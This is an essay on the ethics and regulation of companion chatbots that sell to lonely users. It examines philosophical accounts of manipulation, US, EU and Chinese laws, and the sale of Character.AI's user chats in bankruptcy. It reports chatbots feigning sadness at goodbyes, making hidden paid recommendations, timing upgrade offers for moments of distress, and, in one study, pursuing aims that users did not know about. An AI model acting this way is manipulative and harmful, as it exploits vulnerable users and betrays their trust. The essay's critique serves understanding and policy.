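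Ten years later, Sunstein's *Defining Manipulation* (2025) offered several definitions. The simplest describes manipulation as trickery that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective choice. A broader one replaces "trickery" with "influence", because guilt can manipulate people without fooling them. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein demonstrates by telling the interviewer that if people dislike the book, he will be sad and dispirited, and that with two children and two dogs he doesn't know how he will cope. A companion chatbot might make a similar appeal to its own sadness when a user says goodbye.

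Whether an emotional appeal is manipulative depends partly on whether it is sincere. Suppose a girl cries because her mother is going to miss her school play. In Sunstein's view, real tears may not be manipulative, because a thoughtful mother would want to know how much the play matters to her daughter. Faked tears would mislead the mother about that. When a companion chatbot writes that it is sad the user is leaving, this could inform the user's decision only if the chatbot were sad, and a company that trains it to write such lines has no good evidence that it is. The lines are therefore more like the faked tears.

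The speaker's role matters too. Everyone knows what advertisements are for, so Sunstein thinks we can accept some manipulation in them that we would not accept elsewhere. But someone who studied the psychology of influence to manage their friends would be treating them as instruments, which is inconsistent with friendship. On this view, a sales tactic that is acceptable in a mattress advertisement may be unacceptable from a companion.

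The account is weak because it sets no standard for "sufficiently". Few people reflect deeply before spending $5 in a sweet shop, but it would be odd to say that every sweet shop manipulates its customers. A more definite test could ask whether most users would have accepted the same offer the next afternoon. If they wouldn't, the offer probably depended on catching them when they were too tired or upset to think.

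A sale can be manipulative even if the product is good. According to Sunstein, the philosopher Anne Barnhill built on Noggle's work and added that manipulation typically works against a person's interests. Sunstein objects that someone can be manipulated into buying a car and go on to enjoy it.

### The designer's own test

In *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999) proposed eight principles for designers of technology meant to change what people think or do. One, which they called the golden rule of persuasion, is that designers should never try to persuade people of anything they themselves would not consent to be persuaded of.

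They argued that if a slot machine with a gripping story entices people to gamble away their savings, the blame falls on those who made and bought the machine, and partly on the gamblers, but not on the machine itself. Its makers must also answer for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted, whether or not they wanted it. This standard works better than Noggle's account for the company that tests a thousand wordings, because a company that rewards whatever sells to lonely people can reasonably predict that it will end up exploiting loneliness.

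The golden rule has some gaps. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander describe a father who smokes a pack a day and designs something to make his son quit, although he would refuse to be persuaded himself. He breaks the rule, but they don't think this makes him unethical. The opposite case is more worrying with companion chatbots. A designer who sleeps well beside a partner might happily agree to be offered a voice tier at one in the morning, because the offer wouldn't tempt them. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander suggest choosing the rules for persuasion without knowing whether you will be the persuader or the person being persuaded, so the designer would have to consider being the person who can't sleep.

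The rule also covers only what people are persuaded to do, not how they are persuaded. A designer who would gladly buy the mattress could follow it while hiding the manufacturer's payment. Other principles on the list are meant to prevent this by requiring designers to disclose their motives and methods and forbidding them to misinform anyone. But designers may withhold disclosure if it would significantly undermine "an otherwise ethical goal". A company might claim that selling a decent mattress is such a goal, so the exception should be read narrowly.

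The article also describes an exercise in which Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander asked students each year to invent persuasive products with troubling implications. One was "My Secret Pal", a doll that tells children its secrets so that they will tell it theirs, which their parents can then search. Moon's experiments showed that computers can get people to confide in them by confiding first. A companion app that uses conversations to choose adverts is similar to the doll, but it serves an advertising department instead of parents.

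### The betrayal argument

None of these accounts requires a friendship, although both Noggle and Sunstein think that friendship raises the standard. Critics of selling through companions often have a more specific complaint, which is that it betrays the user. The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Friends care about each other's good, and their advice reflects it.
2. The company behind a companion chatbot invites users to expect that kind of advice from it.
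3. A recommendation that somebody has paid for does not reflect care for the user.
4. It is wrong to invite people to rely on such care and then profit from letting them down.

If all four are true, a company wrongs its users when it sells recommendations from their companion.

The claim about friends is broadly right. Noggle argues that friends implicitly agree not to manipulate each other, and that genuine friendship would be impossible otherwise. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel and colleagues identify benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care as values characteristic of good human relationships, and use them to ask which relationships with an AI assistant are appropriate. But friends also have their own interests, and might recommend the restaurant where their sister works. The claim holds if it means that care limits how friends pursue those interests, so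 that a friend wouldn't recommend a bad mattress to earn a commission, and would mention any commission they did earn.

Whether a company invites the expectation depends on the product. An app that offers a "girlfriend" who remembers your day plainly invites it. A person who grows fond of a general assistant while planning meals may have formed most of the expectation without prompting. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that the user's perception gives the relationship its significance, and that whether the AI reciprocates is largely irrelevant. That helps explain how such relationships affect people, but it isn't enough to establish a betrayal, because viewers can feel close to a newsreader who owes them nothing. We also need to know what the company did to encourage the feeling.

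### Users who know it is software

Knowing that a chatbot is a program, and that nobody can expect a program to care, doesn't always keep people at a distance. The objection that users know this is therefore not a complete answer to the charge of manipulation. Kirk and colleagues recall that Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. The story is a little weaker as evidence than its fame suggests, because it shows only that she wanted privacy, which people also want when they write in a diary.

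*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), a more recent study, comes closer to testing the expectation itself. The researchers had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", a companion they had built. Day pursued its own conversational aims without the participants' knowledge. In interviews afterwards, the researchers revealed those aims and the profile Day had built of each person. Some participants felt empowered, while others became disenchanted.

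They had all known that Day was software, but this had not prepared everyone for it to have an agenda. However, Day wasn't selling anything, the group was small, and people can feel disenchanted without feeling wronged, as they might when they learn how a magic trick works.

The objection is much weaker once we ask whom users trust. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* distinguishes trust in an assistant from trust in its developer, and trust that something is competent from trust that it is aligned, roughly in the sense of being on the user's side. People who know that a thermometer doesn't care about their fever would still feel cheated if its maker had set it to read high to sell aspirin. Similarly, a user can be certain that a companion feels nothing and still expect the company to have built it to give honest advice.

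The company has the same duty to users who expect a companion to try to sell them things. Expecting this doesn't mean they have agreed to it, just as patients who suspect that drug companies pay their doctor have not agreed to bad prescriptions.

### When payment changes the advice

A chatbot's paid recommendation might also be the one a caring friend would have made. The important question is whether the chatbot would have given different advice without the payment, which depends on how the company earns its money.

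If one mattress brand pays the company for every recommendation, the companion will recommend that brand to everyone. If ten mattresses are each equally likely to suit a given user best, the sponsored one will be the best choice for only one user in ten. A 5% commission on all ten would end the favouritism between brands but favour expensive models, since a $900 mattress would earn the company $45 and a $500 one $25. A flat $30 commission on any mattress would remove that bias too. But under all three arrangements, the company earns nothing when the companion suggests keeping the old mattress and drinking less coffee to sleep better.

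The premise is too strong, because payment doesn't show that a particular recommendation is bad. It does give the company a reason to prefer some answers. The user can't see that reason, and a good friend would either not have it or admit to it. This weaker claim is enough for the argument against hidden payments, but not to condemn a companion that says openly what the company earns and gives the same advice it would have given without payment.

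### What can be said for the sellers

People often sell things to their friends. They host parties to sell kitchenware to their neighbours, and insurance agents start with their cousins. Many of these friendships survive because everyone knows about the commission. The risk of damaging an existing friendship also usually restrains the seller. A companion chatbot has no such restraint of its own, and the company that runs it may consider one disappointed user insignificant.

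Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander compared persuasive software with a stockbroker who pushes the shares that earn a bonus, but they thought the software's methods were different. A computer can mislead people without the sweating or trembling voice that may give away a human liar. That advantage is smaller than it was in 1999, because we now also deal with many human sellers through text.

A better defence is that adults may choose such a service. Sunstein gives the example of an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. Consent of this kind can justify manipulation in a way that disclosure alone cannot. A sentence about "commercial partners" in the terms of service is at best disclosure. Real consent would look more like a setting that the user turns on, in the daytime, after reading what the companion will promote and what the company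 will earn.

Even when a user agrees, the relationship may affect the choice. Kirk and colleagues stress that people's preferences shift as they interact with an AI, so three months of interaction will have partly shaped an agreement given at the end of them. This can't invalidate all such consent, because spouses also shape each other's preferences and can still validly agree to things together. But it is a reason to ask the user early, to ask again later, and not to have the companion ask.

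Lonely people may also gain a great deal. Kirk and colleagues cite users who say companions relieve their loneliness, and research suggesting that the perceived support can help prevent suicide. They also cite research linking companions to addiction, depression and anxiety. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* argues that chatbots can be responsive and make people feel connected, but require so little that users miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for one.

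Paid recommendations do some good if they keep a helpful companion free, but that benefit doesn't justify hiding the payments from users. Labels made no clear difference to sales in the book experiment, so a company might be able to disclose the payments it receives and keep most of the revenue.

People who defend this kind of selling because it benefits users can also argue that a companion knows what its user needs. Sunstein accepts that a perfectly informed and well-meaning manipulator could improve people's lives, but notes that real ones rarely know enough and usually have their own agendas. A companion that remembers three months of a user's confidences might know enough, but the company that owns it would still have its own agenda.

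### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would limit companies' freedom to pursue their own interests at users' expense. Jack Balkin of Yale has proposed treating online companies that collect personal information as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in another person's interest because that person has to confide in them and can't easily check their work. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a duty of loyalty, which would bar companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

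The duty suits companion chatbots unusually well because their users confide in them more than most patients confide in their doctors. It wouldn't depend on users recognizing a sales pitch, which few do, or on proof that anyone meant to mislead them. It would also set a sensible rule on payment. A doctor may charge a fee but may not secretly take a commission on the pills. Similarly, a companion company could charge for its service but could not secretly take payment to influence its companion's advice.

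It is harder to say what loyalty requires when a company sells the relationship itself. Someone who talks to a companion for three hours a night may be avoiding other people, or may be housebound and having the best part of their day. A loyal company would have to tell the two apart, because treating them alike would be wrong for one of them, but doing so might make it an intrusive judge of how its customers live.

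In 2019, Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen raised another difficulty: they doubted that a company funded by advertising could be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Balkin's supporters can reply that doctors in private practice also want to make money, but a doctor does not usually earn more when a patient stays to chat. A company that funds its companion chatbot with adverts does, so it faces this conflict every day, and the duty of loyalty might require a different business model.

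A legal promise of loyalty could also lead people to trust companions more than they should, particularly if enforcement were weak. I think that risk is worth taking for apps sold as friends or partners, because users already trust them and get little in return. The case is weaker for general assistants, whose makers have promised less.

### Verdicts on the five versions

The verdicts below apply these philosophers' accounts to the case of the person who can't sleep after a break-up, which none of them judged. The column on hidden influence follows Susser and colleagues, the one on leading astray follows Noggle, and the one on reflective choice follows Sunstein.

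| | Hidden influence | Leading astray | Reflective choice | Betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled mattress advert | No, unless the targeting is hidden | Only if it plays on the break-up | Slightly, at most | No |
| Hidden paid recommendation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voice tier, so the companion can "stay" | Mostly not | Yes, if the company is counting on loneliness | Probably | Partly |
| Chat with the brand's agent | No, if the label is clear | Depends on what it says | Slightly, at most | Only if it poses as the companion |
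| Confidences used for adverts elsewhere | Yes, once the adverts appear | Only if they play on the break-up | Hardly | Yes, of a confidence |

The hidden recommendation is wrong on all of these accounts. Noggle's applies even if the company sincerely believes in the mattress, because leaving out a fact that you know to be relevant is enough for manipulation, and the company knows that the payment is relevant. One of his examples is a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning how much goes on salaries and other overheads. The recommendation could pass only one of the tests here, the golden rule read literally.

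The labelled advert and the brand's agent are mostly acceptable, because the user can recognise a seller in a familiar role. That changes if the agent copies the companion's name or voice, or greets the user as an old friend. The user would then have to keep remembering that the friendliness comes from the brand, not the companion.

The accounts differ most on the voice tier. Its price is on the screen, so little of the influence is hidden unless the app secretly times the offer for moments of distress. On Noggle's account, the company leads people astray if it expects them to pay out of loneliness for something it thinks they would be wiser to refuse, but not if it thinks the voice will comfort them and the price is fair. Under Sunstein's test, the hour and the word "stay" count toward manipulation because they make it hard to consider the price calmly. The company could satisfy all the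 accounts by having the companion mention the tier once, state the cost and suggest deciding in the morning.

When confidences are used elsewhere, the companion has not influenced anyone's purchase that night, so there is no manipulation to assess yet. The mattress advert that appears on another site the next day may be truthful, relevant and easy to ignore, and Noggle and Sunstein would have little objection to it. On the hidden-influence account, it is among the worst of the five cases, because it targets someone at a weak moment and they could hardly discover why they are seeing it. It is also wrong on the betrayal argument, because friends are supposed to keep what we tell them to themselves, whether or not they give us advice.

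## What the law forbids and leaves open

A hidden paid recommendation counts as manipulation under nearly every moral test, and it is also what the law most clearly forbids. The law gives much less protection to an adult whose companion chatbot sells them more of its own service late at night. American rules mostly require companies to disclose facts, such as that a message is an advert or that the speaker is a machine. A few states also limit what a chatbot may sell and how. The European Union bans some manipulation outright, but regulators have to prove a good deal before they can enforce the ban.

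### Who is paying and who is speaking

The main American rule against hidden adverts is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices by almost any business. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to mislead anyone. In 2015 the agency explained how it applies this test to native advertising, meaning adverts that look like the material around them. A clear example is a companion chatbot recommending a mattress in its usual voice when the manufacturer has paid for the recommendation.

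Users cannot sue under Section 5, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. It normally obtains an order to stop, then seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Users can often sue under their state's consumer law, but only if they find out about the payment, and few people in the shopping experiments noticed concealed selling.

California and New York require a different kind of disclosure, about the speaker. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers only systems that remember earlier sessions, ask emotional questions unprompted and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's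 definition as slightly broader, because it requires neither memory nor unprompted questions.

ChatGPT could count as a companion under California's law but not under New York's. California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, and many people use ChatGPT for more than that. New York exempts systems that a company primarily designs and markets for efficiency, research or technical help, so OpenAI would have a better argument for exemption there, even if a particular user talked to ChatGPT every night about a break-up.

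California requires a notice that the chatbot is software only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. Users whom the company knows to be minors must also get a reminder every three hours. New York requires a notice for all users at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours if the conversation continues. Users who already know their companion is software learn nothing new from either notice. Neither law has any rule on adverts or purchases.

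The two states also enforce their laws differently. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the companion law. According to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), the penalty is up to $15,000 a day and goes to a suicide prevention fund. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026.

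### Limits on selling

Utah went further in 2025 by regulating the adverts themselves, but only in mental health chatbots. These hold conversations like those with a therapist, and either the company presents them as able to help with mental health or a reasonable person would believe they can. Such a chatbot may advertise a product in conversation only if it clearly identifies the advert and discloses any sponsorship or business arrangement behind it (Utah Legislature, 2025).

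The company also may not use what a user types to choose which product to advertise or to customise how the advert appears, as the National Law Review explains. Utah's law is unusual because a company can label an advert properly and still break the law by how it chose the advert. If the sleepless user had told a mental health chatbot about the break-up, the company could not have used that information to choose the mattress advert.

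The law makes an exception for adverts for the chatbot itself. A company may use what someone types to decide whether to show one, so a remark about loneliness could trigger an offer of the company's paid tier. The company still could not use the remark to tailor how it presents the offer. Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025) adds that companies may not sell the personal information these chatbots collect, and that Utah's consumer protection division can fine them $2,500 for each offence.

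Utah's law probably doesn't cover a chatbot that a company sells as a girlfriend. It might if the company advertised therapeutic benefits, as campaigners allege Replika's owner did.

Washington comes closest to regulating the voice tier. Governor Bob Ferguson signed the state's companion chatbot law on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). A company that knows a user is under 18, or directs its chatbot at minors, must take reasonable measures to prevent manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship.

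The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) gives eight examples of such techniques. One is simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when a user wants to end a conversation or delete an account, which would cover many of the farewell replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Another is asking for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship".

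This last phrase is quite narrow. A companion that told a 16-year-old it would have to leave unless they upgraded would clearly fall within it. A companion that offers to "stay" by voice until the user falls asleep is promising more time together without threatening to take any away, so the company could argue that the phrase doesn't apply. But the eight techniques are only examples, and a court might find the offer manipulative anyway.

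A violation automatically counts as unfair or deceptive under Washington's consumer protection act, so nobody has to prove separately that the tactic misled a typical user. The attorney general and private individuals can both enforce the law, but the act requires individuals to show an injury to their business or property. Money spent on an upgrade would probably qualify, but distress alone would not.

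Washington's law requires companies to tell adults, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, that the chatbot is not human, but it does not protect adults from the eight techniques. The duty to minors depends on what the company knows or whom it targets, so a company with a general audience has some reason not to find out its users' ages.

Oregon's SB 1546 takes effect on the same day as Washington's law (Mayer Brown, 2026). The Oregon law requires companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. In *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), Morgan Lewis warns companies that complying with California's law is not enough, because California has no comparable ban on manipulative techniques.

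### Bans on manipulation in Europe and China

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It covers companies that supply or use such systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and it protects adults as well as children. To use the ban against a companion app, a regulator would have to show that:

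1. the chatbot used a technique of this kind;
2. the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision;
3. people therefore took a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
4. the decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The harm requirement excludes most of the selling that companions might do. Selling someone a decent mattress at a fair price, or a month of voice calls, doesn't seriously harm them. Under the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time, so the case would be stronger if someone had spent their savings on upgrades over a year. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm, but ordinary, lawful advertising falls outside it, according to the preamble.

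Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, subject to the same harm requirement. The vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and a recent break-up probably does not count. National authorities enforce both bans and can fine violators up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Users can complain to these authorities, but the Act gives them no right to compensation.

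An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, is more useful against selling by companion chatbots because it does not require significant harm. It applies to any business that deals with consumers. In most cases, an enforcer has to show that a practice was likely to make the average consumer make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. If the company could foresee that the practice would affect an especially vulnerable group, the enforcer can consider its likely effect on the average member of that group instead.

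The directive bans aggressive selling as well as misleading selling. One sign of aggressive selling is that the company exploited a specific misfortune it knew about, and the misfortune was serious enough to impair the buyer's judgement. A late-night offer to someone who has just separated from a partner fits this description very well. But it is unclear whether a company "knows" about a break-up if the only record is in its chatbot's memory and no employee has read it. If courts decided that it doesn't, a company could exploit misfortunes on a large scale by leaving all the reading to software.

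The directive also forbids a seller from telling consumers that the seller's job or livelihood will be at risk if they don't buy. A companion chatbot that claimed it would vanish unless the user bought an upgrade would be making a similar appeal. But the seller is the company, not the chatbot, so a court might not apply the ban to that claim. National consumer authorities and courts enforce the directive, and consumers harmed by an unfair practice can claim compensation or end the contract.

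The European Commission has planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with practices that existing consumer law covers poorly. Its 2025 consultation asked about dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities, all of which are relevant to companion apps. Until the EU adopts such a law, regulators must rely on the directive's general tests.

Chinese regulators have tried to regulate the emotional relationship between users and chatbots more directly. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft barred providers from making dependence a design goal, from setting emotional traps that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and from obstructing users who want to leave a companion. It also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous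 use.

Those provisions protect adults too, and internet regulators could enforce them without first proving significant harm. The provisions would therefore apply to the voice tier more easily than the EU's AI Act would. But an "unreasonable decision" is harder to identify than any of the eight techniques in Washington's law, and companies would depend heavily on how officials interpreted the phrase.

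### Five sales under these rules

The table applies these laws to the five ways of selling to the sleepless user, who is an adult.

| | Most relevant rules | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled mattress advert | Generally legal; Utah limits targeting in mental health chatbots | Utah's rule misses most companions |
| Hidden paid recommendation | US deception law and the EU directive | Users rarely notice, so few complain |
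| Voice tier, so the companion can "stay" | EU rules on aggressive selling | American adults have little specific protection |
| Chat with the brand's agent | US and EU rules on disguised advertising | Companion laws exempt many sales bots |
| Confidences used for adverts elsewhere | Privacy law | Users can hardly trace an advert to a conversation |

In the United States, the best argument against the voice tier would be that the offer is unfair under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC would have to show a substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh. It can count small losses to many people as a substantial injury. The company would reply that users could see the price and say no. That reply would be much weaker if logs showed that the company timed its offers for moments of distress or that buyers often cancelled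 the next day.

A brand's chatbot can be exempt from the companion laws because it sells the brand's products. New York exempts systems that only give people information about a business's own products, and California exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service. Washington's exemption is narrower, because a customer-service bot loses it if the bot sustains a relationship across conversations and gives replies likely to stir the user's emotions. A mattress company's bot that remembered users and asked how they were sleeping might therefore count as a companion in Washington, though the only protection an adult would gain is a notice that the bot isn't human.

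Laws about data, rather than persuasion, apply when a company uses what people confide in a chatbot to target adverts on other sites. EU law generally requires explicit consent before a company uses health information for this, which can include a mention of sleeplessness. California's privacy law lets people opt out of having businesses share their data for advertising across sites. Both rules depend on choices users make in a settings menu, perhaps months before they confide anything painful.

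### What happens to the conversations when a company fails

Users who have read a companion company's privacy promises may still not expect another company to acquire their conversations. Character.AI's users faced this prospect when its owner filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Under Chapter 11, a court supervises the company's debts and any sale of its assets. According to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026), the company's chief executive blamed high legal costs, difficulty becoming profitable and investors' worries about lawsuits. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, but the deal excluded users' chats.

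The remaining assets included conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the sale would also include IP addresses, location-related metadata, and risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. Some users had talked to "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

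The attorneys general who opposed the sale cited a line in the privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). A therapist character made a warmer promise when two consumer groups tested it, telling them that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). A court may give the character's promise little weight as a contract, but a user in distress is far more likely to have read it than the privacy policy.

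Under Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, two safeguards apply when a bankrupt company wants to sell personal information that its privacy policy forbids it to pass on. An independent privacy ombudsman must advise the court, and the court must find no sign that the sale would violate other laws. If the policy allows the transfer, these safeguards don't apply. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that Character.AI argued its policy already permitted the transfer. Privacy policies often promise not to sell data in one place and reserve the right to transfer it with the business in another, so both sides of a dispute may be able to cite the same policy.

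In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for an ombudsman, as did the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases. The judge encouraged the company to consider appointing one but did not require it. The states also set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of these conditions in the company's standard contract for bidders.

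The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Its contract required a court order that would transfer the chats without anyone's further consent and free the buyer from liability for past conversations. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI's assurances about consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and that the buyer made no privacy commitments for the period after it. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deal also covered Character.AI's accounts with advertising networks. These terms would not stop the new owner from using what users confided in old chats to target adverts, though there is no evidence that it plans to.

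On 24 November, a larger group of 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. They argued that state law bars the sale of such chats and that nobody may take over the platform without the safeguards that companion-chatbot laws require. The same day, the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder, after Character.AI revealed that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind it.

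Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction in December with a bid worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part at $24.7 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said the new owner would keep the app running and chats would transfer so users could keep their characters and histories. It also said no accounts or data of users under 18 would transfer.

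Excluding minors meets one of the states' main demands, but the sale would still transfer adults' conversations with therapist characters. The court had not approved the sale by 5 December and had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. If the judge approves the sale, the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

The company's point about continuity is reasonable, because deleting the chats could mean losing the companion for someone attached to a character, and many users would probably prefer a new owner. But the company could let each adult choose, before the sale closed, whether to transfer or delete their account. A duty of loyalty on Character.AI alone would not be enough either, because users would need the buyer to owe them the same duty.

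### Objections to stricter rules

Companies complain that the companion laws are vague. Before California's bill became law, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. MultiState has a similar concern about how the laws in Oregon and Washington separate companions from customer-service bots. Some of the prohibitions are vague too. Washington's list includes "excessive praise" designed to foster attachment, and nobody can say exactly when praise becomes excessive. A company that fears lawsuits might make its chatbot colder towards every teenager, including those who benefit from encouragement.

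More precise definitions are easier to evade. New York's law covers only chatbots that meet all three parts of its test, so a company might escape it just by removing its companion's unprompted emotional questions. Washington's clause on purchases avoids both vagueness and easy evasion fairly well, because it targets a recognisable sales pitch that a court can look for in the chatbot's own words.

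Free speech is a more serious obstacle in the United States. Courts readily allow governments to ban misleading adverts and to require short factual disclosures, so rules against hidden payments would probably survive a challenge. Bans on truthful advertising need a stronger justification. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors. Companies could cite that decision against Utah's limits on using conversations to target adverts, although people confiding in a mental health chatbot have a stronger claim to privacy than doctors writing prescriptions.

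A companion that acts sad when an adult logs off isn't clearly advertising anything, so a ban on such replies might face an even harder test. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI. An executive order also created a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws on free-speech and interstate-commerce grounds, though the order does not override those laws as an act of Congress could, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

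Stricter rules could also lead companies to withdraw free services, depending on how much each rule costs them. Requiring companies to disclose paid recommendations should cost them little, since labels seem to reduce sales only slightly. Banning all adverts in companion apps would cost much more, because few users subscribe. The cost of limiting late-night upgrade offers falls somewhere in between, but only the companies know how much they earn from such offers.

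Character.AI's bankruptcy gives some support to the worry about costs, since its chief executive named legal expenses among the causes. But families had sued the company over suicides and self-harm, not over its adverts, and it was also struggling to make a profit. The bankruptcy also suggests that a state that adds to these companies' costs should decide what happens to users' conversations if a company fails.
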